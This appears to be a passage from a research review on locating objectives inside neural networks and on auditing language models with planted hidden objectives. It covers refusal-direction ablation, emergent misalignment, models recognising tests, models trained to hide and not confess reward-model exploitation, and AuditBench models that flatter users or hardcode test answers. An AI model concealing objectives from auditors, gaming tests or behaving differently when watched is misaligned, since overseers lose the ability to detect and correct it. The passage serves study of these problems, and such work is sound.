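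No published study seems to carry out all four steps, although several cover some of them. Langosco and colleagues built separating environments and tested rival candidates, but did not predict the results from the actor's internals. Brown and Young predicted behaviour in new situations without looking inside. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) came closest on the third step in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They identified variables inside language models that play a causal role in a task, and used them to predict whether the models would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. These predictions were better than ones based on features chosen without regard to their causal role, but they concern whether a model will succeed, not which of two outcomes it will pursue. The edits to the maze network and the Sokoban agent changed where each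 one went, but did not test a registered prediction about an objective. Anthropic researchers also checked whether their audit model would exploit biases withheld from its training, but this tested an objective they already knew, not one inferred from internals.

Brown and Young's agents would be good subjects for the whole experiment, because the code and data are public and the agents' preferences are already documented. An investigator could receive the weights without the training histories and try to rank the objects by preference.

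### Situations nobody thinks of, and networks that recognise the test

The experiment can only separate objectives that somebody has listed. Shah and colleagues similarly note that more varied training helps prevent goal misgeneralization, but that it is hard to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels worked because the researchers already knew which coincidence to remove.

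A few tests can distinguish many candidate objectives, but the list of candidates may be incomplete. If 16 features always coincide in training, four mazes could be enough to find which one a mouse pursues. Each feature gets a different four-digit code of zeros and ones, and each maze uses one digit of the code, with the features whose digit is 0 on the left and the rest on the right. If the mouse pursues one of the 16 features, its four choices will match that feature's code. But there are only 16 such codes, so a mouse that pursues a seventeenth feature, which nobody listed, will also match the code of a listed one. Extra mazes would usually expose the mistake, but not if the unlisted feature moves together with the listed one, and nobody will have thought to separate them.

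A computer can do part of the search for test situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* trains agents on environments chosen for high regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's reward, and finds that this helps against goal misgeneralization. An investigator could search for high regret in the same way, since a network that pursues a stand-in for the reward does worst where the stand-in and the reward differ. However, the search can find only situations that its environment generator can produce, and high regret may also result from incompetence.

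The other danger is that the network recognises the test. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that frontier language models can tell artificial evaluations from real use. They also extended their construction to six labels. After training on three of them, the model consistently refused on the other three. In another version, the labels were years, and training on tasks from 2025 left the model poor at tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks improved it only on 2026 tasks. An investigator who trained such a model on each year's tasks and then tested it on them would find nothing wrong, but still could not say what it would do the year after.

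Explicit labels make this easy to see, whereas a real model would have to pick up subtler signs that it is being tested. If it did, a separating environment would reveal only what the model does in tests. Internal evidence might help. An investigator could check whether the located objective is active in the same way during ordinary use, or remove a feature that seems to represent "this is a test" and see whether the model's choice changes. If it doesn't, the model may not be treating the test differently, or it may recognise tests through another feature that the investigator has not found.

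## Whether an objective sits in one place or is spread across the network

If an investigator removes one feature that a model uses to recognise tests, the model may still recognise them through another. An objective could be spread out in the same way, or have no counterpart inside the network. Suppose a mouse controlled by a network reliably finds cheese. One variable in the network might hold the target, and a search process might use it, so that changing the variable from "cheese" to "gem" would send the mouse to gems. The network might instead hold several representations of the target, either as copies or as different targets for different circumstances. It might have only habits, such as turning towards nearby yellow things and leaving dead ends, which together usually lead to the cheese. Or "it pursues cheese" might only summarise the mouse's behaviour, without corresponding to any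 identifiable part of the network.

| Arrangement | Probing | Ablation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable and a search | Finds the target in one place, in every maze | The mouse can still navigate but heads nowhere in particular | One edit sends it to a new target from any start |
| Several representations | Finds the target in several places | Removing one changes little, or changes only some situations | Redirects the mouse fully only if it covers all the active ones |
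| Habits | Finds the cues that trigger habits, and little about a target beyond the raw input | Removes one habit and leaves the rest | Strengthens or weakens existing habits but cannot install a new target |
| Observer's summary | Finds whatever happens to go with the behaviour | Damages skill and direction together | Changes behaviour piecemeal, and full redirection takes retraining |

Real results match these rows only roughly. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that other attention heads carried the same information as the ones they had identified, which fits the row on several representations. Bush's Craftax agent fits the row on habits.

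### Why training might produce one objective or many habits

The main argument for expecting an objective to sit in a single variable is that training tends to find compact solutions that cover many cases, and a search procedure that works for any target is compact. Suppose a mouse lives in one fixed maze of 1,000 squares and has to reach any of 20 targets on request. Storing the best move from every square to every target takes 20,000 entries. A map of whether each square opens onto each of its four neighbours takes 4,000 entries, and the network then needs only a search procedure and a place to store the current target. If the target never changes, storing the best move from each square takes 1,000 entries, fewer than the map. So compression is a reason to expect a separate target variable mainly when training varies the target.

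Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts from Turner's point that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Because those computations ran in particular circumstances, the theory predicts that a trained agent will end up with many "shards", influences on its decisions that are each activated by certain circumstances. A mouse might have one shard that draws it to cheese it can see and another that draws it to the corner. Brown and Young's maze agents, whose preferences vary in strength, somewhat fit this description, and *Searching for Goals* compares the Craftax agent's grafted weights to shards.

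Even training that rewards planning may not produce a separate planner. A chess grandmaster with one second per move cannot search far, so she relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching and skips steps whose outcome she already knows. A network might similarly mix fragments of search with shortcuts, with no point at which it clearly becomes an optimizer. If this view is right, a language model should use different circuits for chess and for Go, even though one search algorithm can play both.

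### Goal realism and goal reductionism

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a blog essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published by AI Optimists, makes a more radical argument. It mainly disputes the claim that training will probably produce schemers, models that behave well in training for ulterior motives, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope answer that a similar count would predict that networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, whereas networks mostly do well on new examples.

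Counting goals would make more sense under what Belrose and Pope call goal realism, the view that a network's goal is a basic fact about it that explains the rest of its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many context-specific heuristics, which people may or may not find it useful to sum up as a goal. Belrose later called this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accept some form of counting.

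One of their arguments is about efficiency. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current one, and cannot specialise. The same point applies to the maze with one target. The argument is harder to apply to language models, because their users give them a different task in every conversation.

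Their other main argument is that an inner objective might not determine behaviour even if it existed. They imagine a hospital planner that gets *N* operation plans from a language model, runs each through a classifier that estimates the odds of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. With a large *N*, they expect it to find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is like this and always gets the lowest score. The planner will choose such a plan about 1% of the time if *N* is 10 and 99.3% of the time if *N* is 5,000, although its objective is the same and in the same place in both cases.

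The planner is still an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and its objective is very easy to find. An objective can therefore sit in one place, but the example shows that an investigator who has found it also needs to know which options the system generates and how many it compares. The chess network that could rate the best move highest and still play another is a similar case.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection favors both aims about equally where nearly every dot is a fly. They reply that there is no precise fact about the frog's aim, and that evolution only selects for frogs that act well in situations they are likely to meet. But a certificate is mostly about situations that training did not cover. If someone throws black beads into the pond, it matters whether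 the frog's visual system responds to wings or only to dark spots, and an investigator could find out by examining its nerves.

A reader's comment on the essay uses simplicity to argue against it. "Pursue whatever is in this slot" is a shorter specification than one that also fills in the slot, so a preference for simple designs might produce a slot and leave its contents to chance. The argument applies only to a system that would behave well in training whatever its goal, and the commenter does not expect agents like the one in CoinRun to do so.

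### Refusal

Language models supply the best-known evidence that a broad tendency can have a simple location. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones; for example, one model asked about the benefits of yoga answered that yoga could be dangerous.

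In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and that a model can still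 represent a request as harmful after a trick has suppressed its refusal.

Refusal is a kind of response, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model tries to bring it about. In the yoga answer, the model gave a reason that fitted the topic, which looks flexible, but a model that has learned how refusals usually read would do the same. Refusal would look more like an objective if the model, given a choice of conversations, picked those in which it could refuse. The harmfulness direction is closer to a criterion because it seems to rate requests, but it doesn't rate the results of the model's own actions.

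### Persona vectors

Researchers have used the same kind of subtraction to find directions, called persona vectors, for character traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, prompted two models to answer questions with and without a trait, subtracted the average activations without the trait from those with it, and then added the difference to the models' activations at increasing strengths. One of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, scored both models' answers for the trait from 0 to 100. Of the 53 traits, the nine "agentic" ones, including "goal-oriented", are the most relevant here.

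All nine agentic traits were already strong in both models without steering. The strongest steering raised their scores by an average of 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 points for general traits such as sarcasm. Zeng and colleagues conclude that agentic behaviour is a default of these models and not a separate dimension. The evidence is limited, because a trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, and because the models only described what they would do as agents.

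A method can fail to extract a direction that the model does have. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" answers that the method needs, but a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model (one with some further training) worked when Zeng and colleagues added it to the original. In a related case, *PERSONA* (2026) found that traits in conflict with safety training, such as being self-interested, resisted even strong steering.

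A persona vector mostly describes how a model acts. A "goal-oriented" vector doesn't identify the goal, and a sarcastic model could have any aim. A "self-interested" vector comes closer to describing an objective because it implies a preference between outcomes, but an investigator would still have to show that the model compares options by how well they serve its own interests. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats such vectors as summaries of what a model represents, not as complete accounts of the mechanism.

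### Shared directions behind emergent misalignment

The strongest candidates for an objective that sits in one place come from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice on subjects such as car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

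They compared 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features before and after this training, then steered with each of the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. Ten had the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less frequent. The increase in this feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the misalignment test detected nothing.

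Similar results in open models suggest a common mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked attention heads by how far each pushed the activations towards a misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Restoring the original outputs of each version's top five heads lowered misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. The test used nine prompts, and all three versions began as the same model, so some overlap is unsurprising.

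However, a single direction does not explain all of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did produce errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the change is stable, since seemingly minor properties of the training data could produce or erase it.

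Wang and colleagues interpret the toxic persona as a simulated character that the model learned from its original training text. If so, the direction selects a character, much as further training selected Alice over Bob, and does not itself hold an objective. The character might still have aims. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that most features that cause misalignment make a model talk about gaining power and control. But the models were only answering single questions, and nobody in these studies ran the retargeting test, which would check whether a steered model tries another route to power when one is closed.

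### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Several of these arguments rely on the inference that if changing a part of the network changes a behaviour, the behaviour comes from that part. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on factual knowledge, which is easier to check than goals. They used the language model GPT-J and 652 facts that the model could state correctly.

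Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a network. For example, GPT-J-style models complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". In one illustration, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923, and it drops to 0.001 when noise scrambles the words "Space Needle". The method then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.5, those layers' tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54, and one would say that they carry much of the fact.

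Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model state something false, and tested whether edits worked better in layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that the method succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation to explain. But with other editing methods, and with other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

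Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They studied two models and simple facts, and caution that other kinds of knowledge may differ.

Later work on traits has had mixed results. Vetter and colleagues found that steering with a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. But how much fine-tuning had increased a feature did not predict how well steering with it worked, and the best features for causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, steering worked with all 11 directions, so it could not show which of them a model normally uses. Haseeb and Tahir had more success, because their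 top heads outperformed all ten random sets they tried for each model, but random sets are a weak comparison. A harder test would compare the located heads with whichever others are easiest to edit, because Hase and colleagues' results suggest that editing other places often works well.

If editing one place in a network redirects its behaviour, that place can control the outcome, but the network may not normally keep its objective there. Suppose a network computes its target in layer 5, passes it along, and uses it to choose a move in layer 20. Writing a new target into layer 10 would redirect the network, although layer 10 neither computes the target nor uses it. To show that the network normally keeps its objective in a given place, an investigator would also have to change the target in ordinary ways, such as moving the cheese, and check that blocking the resulting change at that place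 stops the behaviour from changing. The edits to the maze network's cheese channels met part of this standard.

Much of the evidence that a network has an objective does not depend on knowing exactly where the objective is located. If an edit successfully retargets the network, it shows that the network keeps its target separate from its skill, wherever the edit was made. Location matters more for monitoring, because an edit can work at a place the network does not normally use. Someone who reads the objective from such a place could miss a change of goal.

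### Certifying an objective without a location

If an objective is spread across a network, a certificate would have to describe how the network selects its actions. For the hospital planner, it would have to give the mix of plans that the language model proposes, the classifier's score for each kind of plan, and the value of *N*. Together these predict both the 1% and the 99.3%, while the statement "it minimises the odds of a lawsuit" predicts neither figure.

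A description of a network of habits has to give the conditions that trigger each habit, its strength, and how the habits combine. Suppose a mouse's pull towards visible cheese is 2 − 0.3*d*, where *d* is its distance from the cheese in squares, and its pull towards the top right corner is always 0.8. The two pulls are equal at four squares, so the mouse should go for cheese nearer than that and ignore cheese farther away. It would be false to say that the mouse pursues cheese or that it pursues the corner, but an investigator could still certify the rule for a stated range of mazes and test whether the switch comes at four squares.

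The investigator would also need to show that nothing important is missing from the description. One way is to replace all activations outside the description with those from an unrelated maze and see whether the mouse makes the same choices. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar check, an erasure test, on the Sokoban network and found that the channels outside the plan mattered a little too.

A network that generates options and compares them by scores that many of its parts contribute to is an inner optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, on a generous reading of "explicitly represented". A network that has only habits is not, but a certificate describing those habits can still serve as a warning that together they lead to an outcome nobody intended.

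Habits interact, so an investigator would have to test them in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Zeng and colleagues steered one model with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, and some traits that worked well alone weakened each other when combined. Their full list of 53 traits has 1,378 pairs and 23,426 groups of three. There may be fewer combinations to test than this. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an analysis of 275 roles that a model can play, which found that the roles differ along only a handful of directions, mainly one called the assistant axis. If habits also reduce to a few dimensions, an investigator could test combinations along those dimensions instead of one by one.

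## What audits of models with hidden objectives have found

Most of the experiments so far tested candidate objectives that the experimenters had listed in advance. Auditors receive a model without such a list and have to work out whether it has an objective or behaviour that it does not disclose, and which one. Nobody knows the true objectives of ordinary models, so researchers practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw, and check the auditors' answers against it. The results apply to other models only if the planted flaw is roughly as hard to find as a natural one.

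### A model that plays to its reward model

In the best-known exercise, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective concerns reward models, which companies use to train chat models. A reward model is a second network that learns to imitate people's judgements of a chat model's answers, and training then favours the answers it rates highly. A chat model that learned about the reward model's mistakes could exploit them.

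The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python code that names variables in a style Python programmers avoid, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented paper abstracts, memos, chat logs and webinar transcripts that reported all 52 biases as facts. Many of these documents cited a fictional Oxford study. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases, using example conversations and then reinforcement learning. No example showed it exploiting the other five, and the simulated reward did not depend on them.

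At this stage of training, the model sometimes admitted what it was doing when asked. So the researchers made one of the 47 biases a penalty for any answer suggesting that errors in reward models affect a model's behavior. The reinforcement learning also included attempts to extract a confession.

The researchers used the five remaining biases to test whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits. It exploited them far more often after the second stage than before. In another test, the researchers showed the model several news articles and then asked about one of them. A different article reported a new bias, such as a fondness for putting text in code blocks. The model sometimes used a code block in its answer, but less often when the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. This gap was near zero for the original Haiku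 and for the model that had only read the invented documents, and it grew during the second stage. When the researchers skipped the documents and ran only the second stage, the model behaved this way much less.

These results are fairly strong evidence against the explanation that the model learned only a simple list of habits. But Marks and colleagues count a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective in many settings, including new ones. They do not require the model to represent the objective or to search, so their claim is weaker than the claim that it is an inner optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

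### Four teams

Nobody told the teams how the model had been trained to misbehave. They first looked for anything worrying. The plan was then to show them one odd behaviour and ask them to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The behaviour was ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five biases left out of the second stage of training. To succeed, a team had to attribute this behaviour to biases that the model had learned about, and name more than 90% of those biases.

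Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample had 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which (0.01%) came from the invented documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages.

| Team | Access | Route to the invented documents | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature active on a sentence about worrying AI behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
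| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Features of odd answers, then prompting, then another feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Prompting, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | None | 14+ | 70+ |

One researcher solved the problem for the first team by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and going through the features active at the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on training texts about reward model biases.

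The second team collected odd answers and found a feature that was active when the model suddenly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Similar features led the team to training conversations that still contained the model's private notes, which the researchers had forgotten to remove from 44 of about 70,000 conversations. The team then used the label on these notes in prompts to get the model to reveal more odd behaviours. When the team listed the behaviours in a prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward model biases.

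The third team used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. It began a private note reminding the model not to mention something, and drew hundreds of continuations. Some of them mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the data for these terms, the team searched for Carlos Mendoza, a name from a training example, and found one of the invented documents. This worked because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing a few names. Marks and colleagues think a search for the terms from the continuations would have succeeded moments later.

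The fourth team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10, but the team found less than 15% of the related behaviours and never found their cause. Without the data, the team could not rule out that someone had trained each oddity directly. The team could have succeeded in principle if it had known about the Oxford study, because the model describes the study and all 52 biases to anyone who asks about it.

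### What the features added

Marks and colleagues at first took the first team's success to mean that sparse autoencoders had uncovered something the model knew but would not disclose. They then tried semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query, using the first team's sentence as the query and a small, unrelated model to compare meanings. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search did not use the model under audit, so the feature behind the team's success may have responded to any text about AI systems misbehaving.

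Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, describes a case where the two methods give different results. An auditor sees chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why. A search for similar training texts returns more recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward model biases as well as some about cooking.

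A feature can also reveal the link before anyone has noticed an odd answer. In a sparse autoencoder with a million features, 83 were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, across 100 ordinary questions. Two of the 83 were about reward model biases, and an auditor could read through all 83 in an afternoon. This is probably the best evidence that the features added something, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they thought of checking those markers only after seeing such a feature active there.

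Prompting also revealed a good deal. With the third team's kind of prefilling, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or the training process built around them, and 16% described particular behaviours, even though the model had been trained to resist such attacks. When the model also wrote the user's side of the conversation, the simulated user mentioned the biases in 1.2% of conversations. When it continued a plain text about "the assistant", 11.4% of continuations revealed crucial information. But the model also mentioned the biases in 2.4% of texts it wrote from an empty prompt, which suggests that content from the invented documents was unusually easy to elicit. Adding random noise to the model's activations extracted the secret less than 1% of the time.

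The three successful teams used features or prompting to find a few hundred documents. Once a team had these documents, it could identify the biases by reading them or by asking the model for a list.

A replication on a different model found prompting much less useful. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents. In the second stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The model exploited the held-out biases, as Haiku had. After training against confessions, it almost never confessed to an automated interrogator, even one that knew the biases. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation or continue plain text had worked on Haiku, but both methods failed almost completely on Llama. Marks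 and colleagues had cut short their training against confessions for technical reasons, which may explain part of the difference.

The replication used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, without the invented documents. The researchers looked at the 20 features most active on the assistant's marker. One of them was also active on the invented documents and when the model exploited a bias, such as by quoting a country's population for no reason, adding needless decimal places or encouraging people to vote. In the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Some of the biases do make an answer look more technical, but that would not explain the encouragement to vote. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues held no auditing game, so it's unclear whether an auditor would have followed up on a feature that mostly looked like chemistry.

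### Knowledge of the biases or an objective

These audits located features associated with the biased behaviour and information the model had learned about the biases. It is less clear that they located an objective that the model uses to generate its output.

Anthropic's summary reports that switching the reward model features on and off showed that they caused the model to put chocolate in the omelette. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) traced circuits in the same audit model and found mechanisms involved in pursuing the hidden goal within the model's representation of the assistant character it plays. This fits with the features that are nearly always active on the assistant's marker, and it suggests a standing disposition rather than a response triggered by recipes or poems.

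In steering experiments, Marks and colleagues strengthened or weakened one feature at a time and measured how this changed the probability of a biased answer. Features about reward model biases had large effects. For some biases, though, strengthening the feature made the biased answer less likely, and the researchers did not know why. The method also worked better with large interventions than with small ones, so they were unsure whether the same settings would work on another model.

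Even if the features had behaved perfectly, two explanations of the model's behavior would remain. The model might consider several possible answers, estimate how a reward model would score each, and give the one with the highest score. Or training might have strengthened a general association that makes the model more likely to include something in its answers if it has read that reward models score it highly. Under the second explanation, the model would still exploit the held-out biases and the new ones from the news articles, but without comparing possible answers. It would also stop adding chocolate if its knowledge of the biases were switched off.

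Setting two preferences against each other could distinguish the accounts. Suppose the articles report that reward models add 2 points for chocolate and subtract 5 for any recipe that takes more than ten minutes, and melting the chocolate would push the recipe over the limit. A model that compares scores should leave the chocolate out, but include it if the bonus rises to 8. If the model only has an association with things reward models like, there is no reason to expect it to switch near 5. The held-out biases and the news articles cannot settle this because each involves one preference at a time.

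### An automated auditor with 13 sets of tools

Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team cannot repeat an audit once it knows the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and expressing scepticism about AI regulation.

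Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The researchers planted it with either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the model either on cleaned-up answers to questions that had previously drawn a confession, or with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions. Models trained with KTO confessed less.

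The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Each set of tools got 896 runs, 16 for each model.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's side, or continuing plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
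| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester of model behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. None of the white-box tools, which look inside the audited model, did as well. On average, they beat ordinary chat only on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

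The training method greatly affected how often the agent succeeded. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned from documents and had the milder training. On the hardest kind, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's 58.0% came mostly from models that had learned from documents. Continuing plain text, with a helper, found more than 80% of the behaviours in those models, perhaps because they had learned from plain text.

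Looking inside the model helped a lot in some cases. On a model trained on documents, the agent found the scepticism about AI laws in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 runs, because features about regulation and criticism of governments prompted it to ask about AI policy. But other tools did better on the same model, and two that used a helper succeeded in 15 runs.

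### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

The researchers tested some tools separately from the agent by checking whether their output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but still did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue plain text, it never did. When it prefilled an answer, it often used words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper made such a difference because it took over the work of thinking up unusual prompts.

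Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. With Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it tested ideas taken from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. It identified the model that always defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60.

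Finally, recognising evidence for a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its sparse autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the transcripts described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent reported sycophancy.

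A stronger agent would probably close some of this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the human teams in the first audit did follow up vague clues, though they took up to 31 researcher-hours. The third problem seems the hardest to fix with better tools, because someone has to infer cheating on tests from a feature about programming contests. The benchmark is also less relevant to objectives because the agent only has to describe a behaviour. "It flatters users" is a full answer even if nobody knows whether the model is pursuing anything by flattering them.

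### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to read

A model organism has usually been trained briefly on one narrow subject, which may leave unusually clear traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting the same behaviour in different ways, using two small models with about a billion weights each and three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military.

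They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Six methods added training to a finished model. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, rebuilt part of the model's original training with data altered to favour the quirk. They also trained "students", which learned a quirk only from the answers of a model that already had it. This gave 61 models and 96 students. An automated investigator then tried to identify the quirks with tools such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

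The tools' success rates varied widely between models that behaved alike. The activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, 16.3% of the time in comparable students, and 10.8% of the time in models trained with the more realistic method. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Diluting the quirk's training data with an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons, the activation oracles did worse with dilution twice, better twice and about the same four times.

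These results cast doubt on any success rate based on only one way of planting a behaviour. The tools also did best when they could compare the model with its version from before the training. The models were tiny and the quirks trivial, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to a large model with a dangerous objective. But it is hard to see why the tools' success would depend less on how a behaviour was trained in when the model is larger.

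A tool may also seem to reveal what is inside a model when simply asking the model would have worked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what models would say about themselves. They trained 720 models on rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts like its colour and year. Some also learned to give the true reason for each decision, some learned to give a false reason that mentioned only irrelevant facts, and some learned no explanation. An automated auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, wrote down its guess at the rule, and used that guess to predict the model's other decisions.

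A tool can improve these predictions only by as much as it adds to what the auditor already has. If *D* is the set of decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it, the best possible accuracies satisfy

Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The quantity *I* is the mutual information between the tool's output and the decision, given everything else the auditor has. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats. If the tool removes 0.005 nats of uncertainty about the decision, no auditor can gain more than √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, from it. If the model's explanation already determines the decision, the tool can add nothing.

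| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
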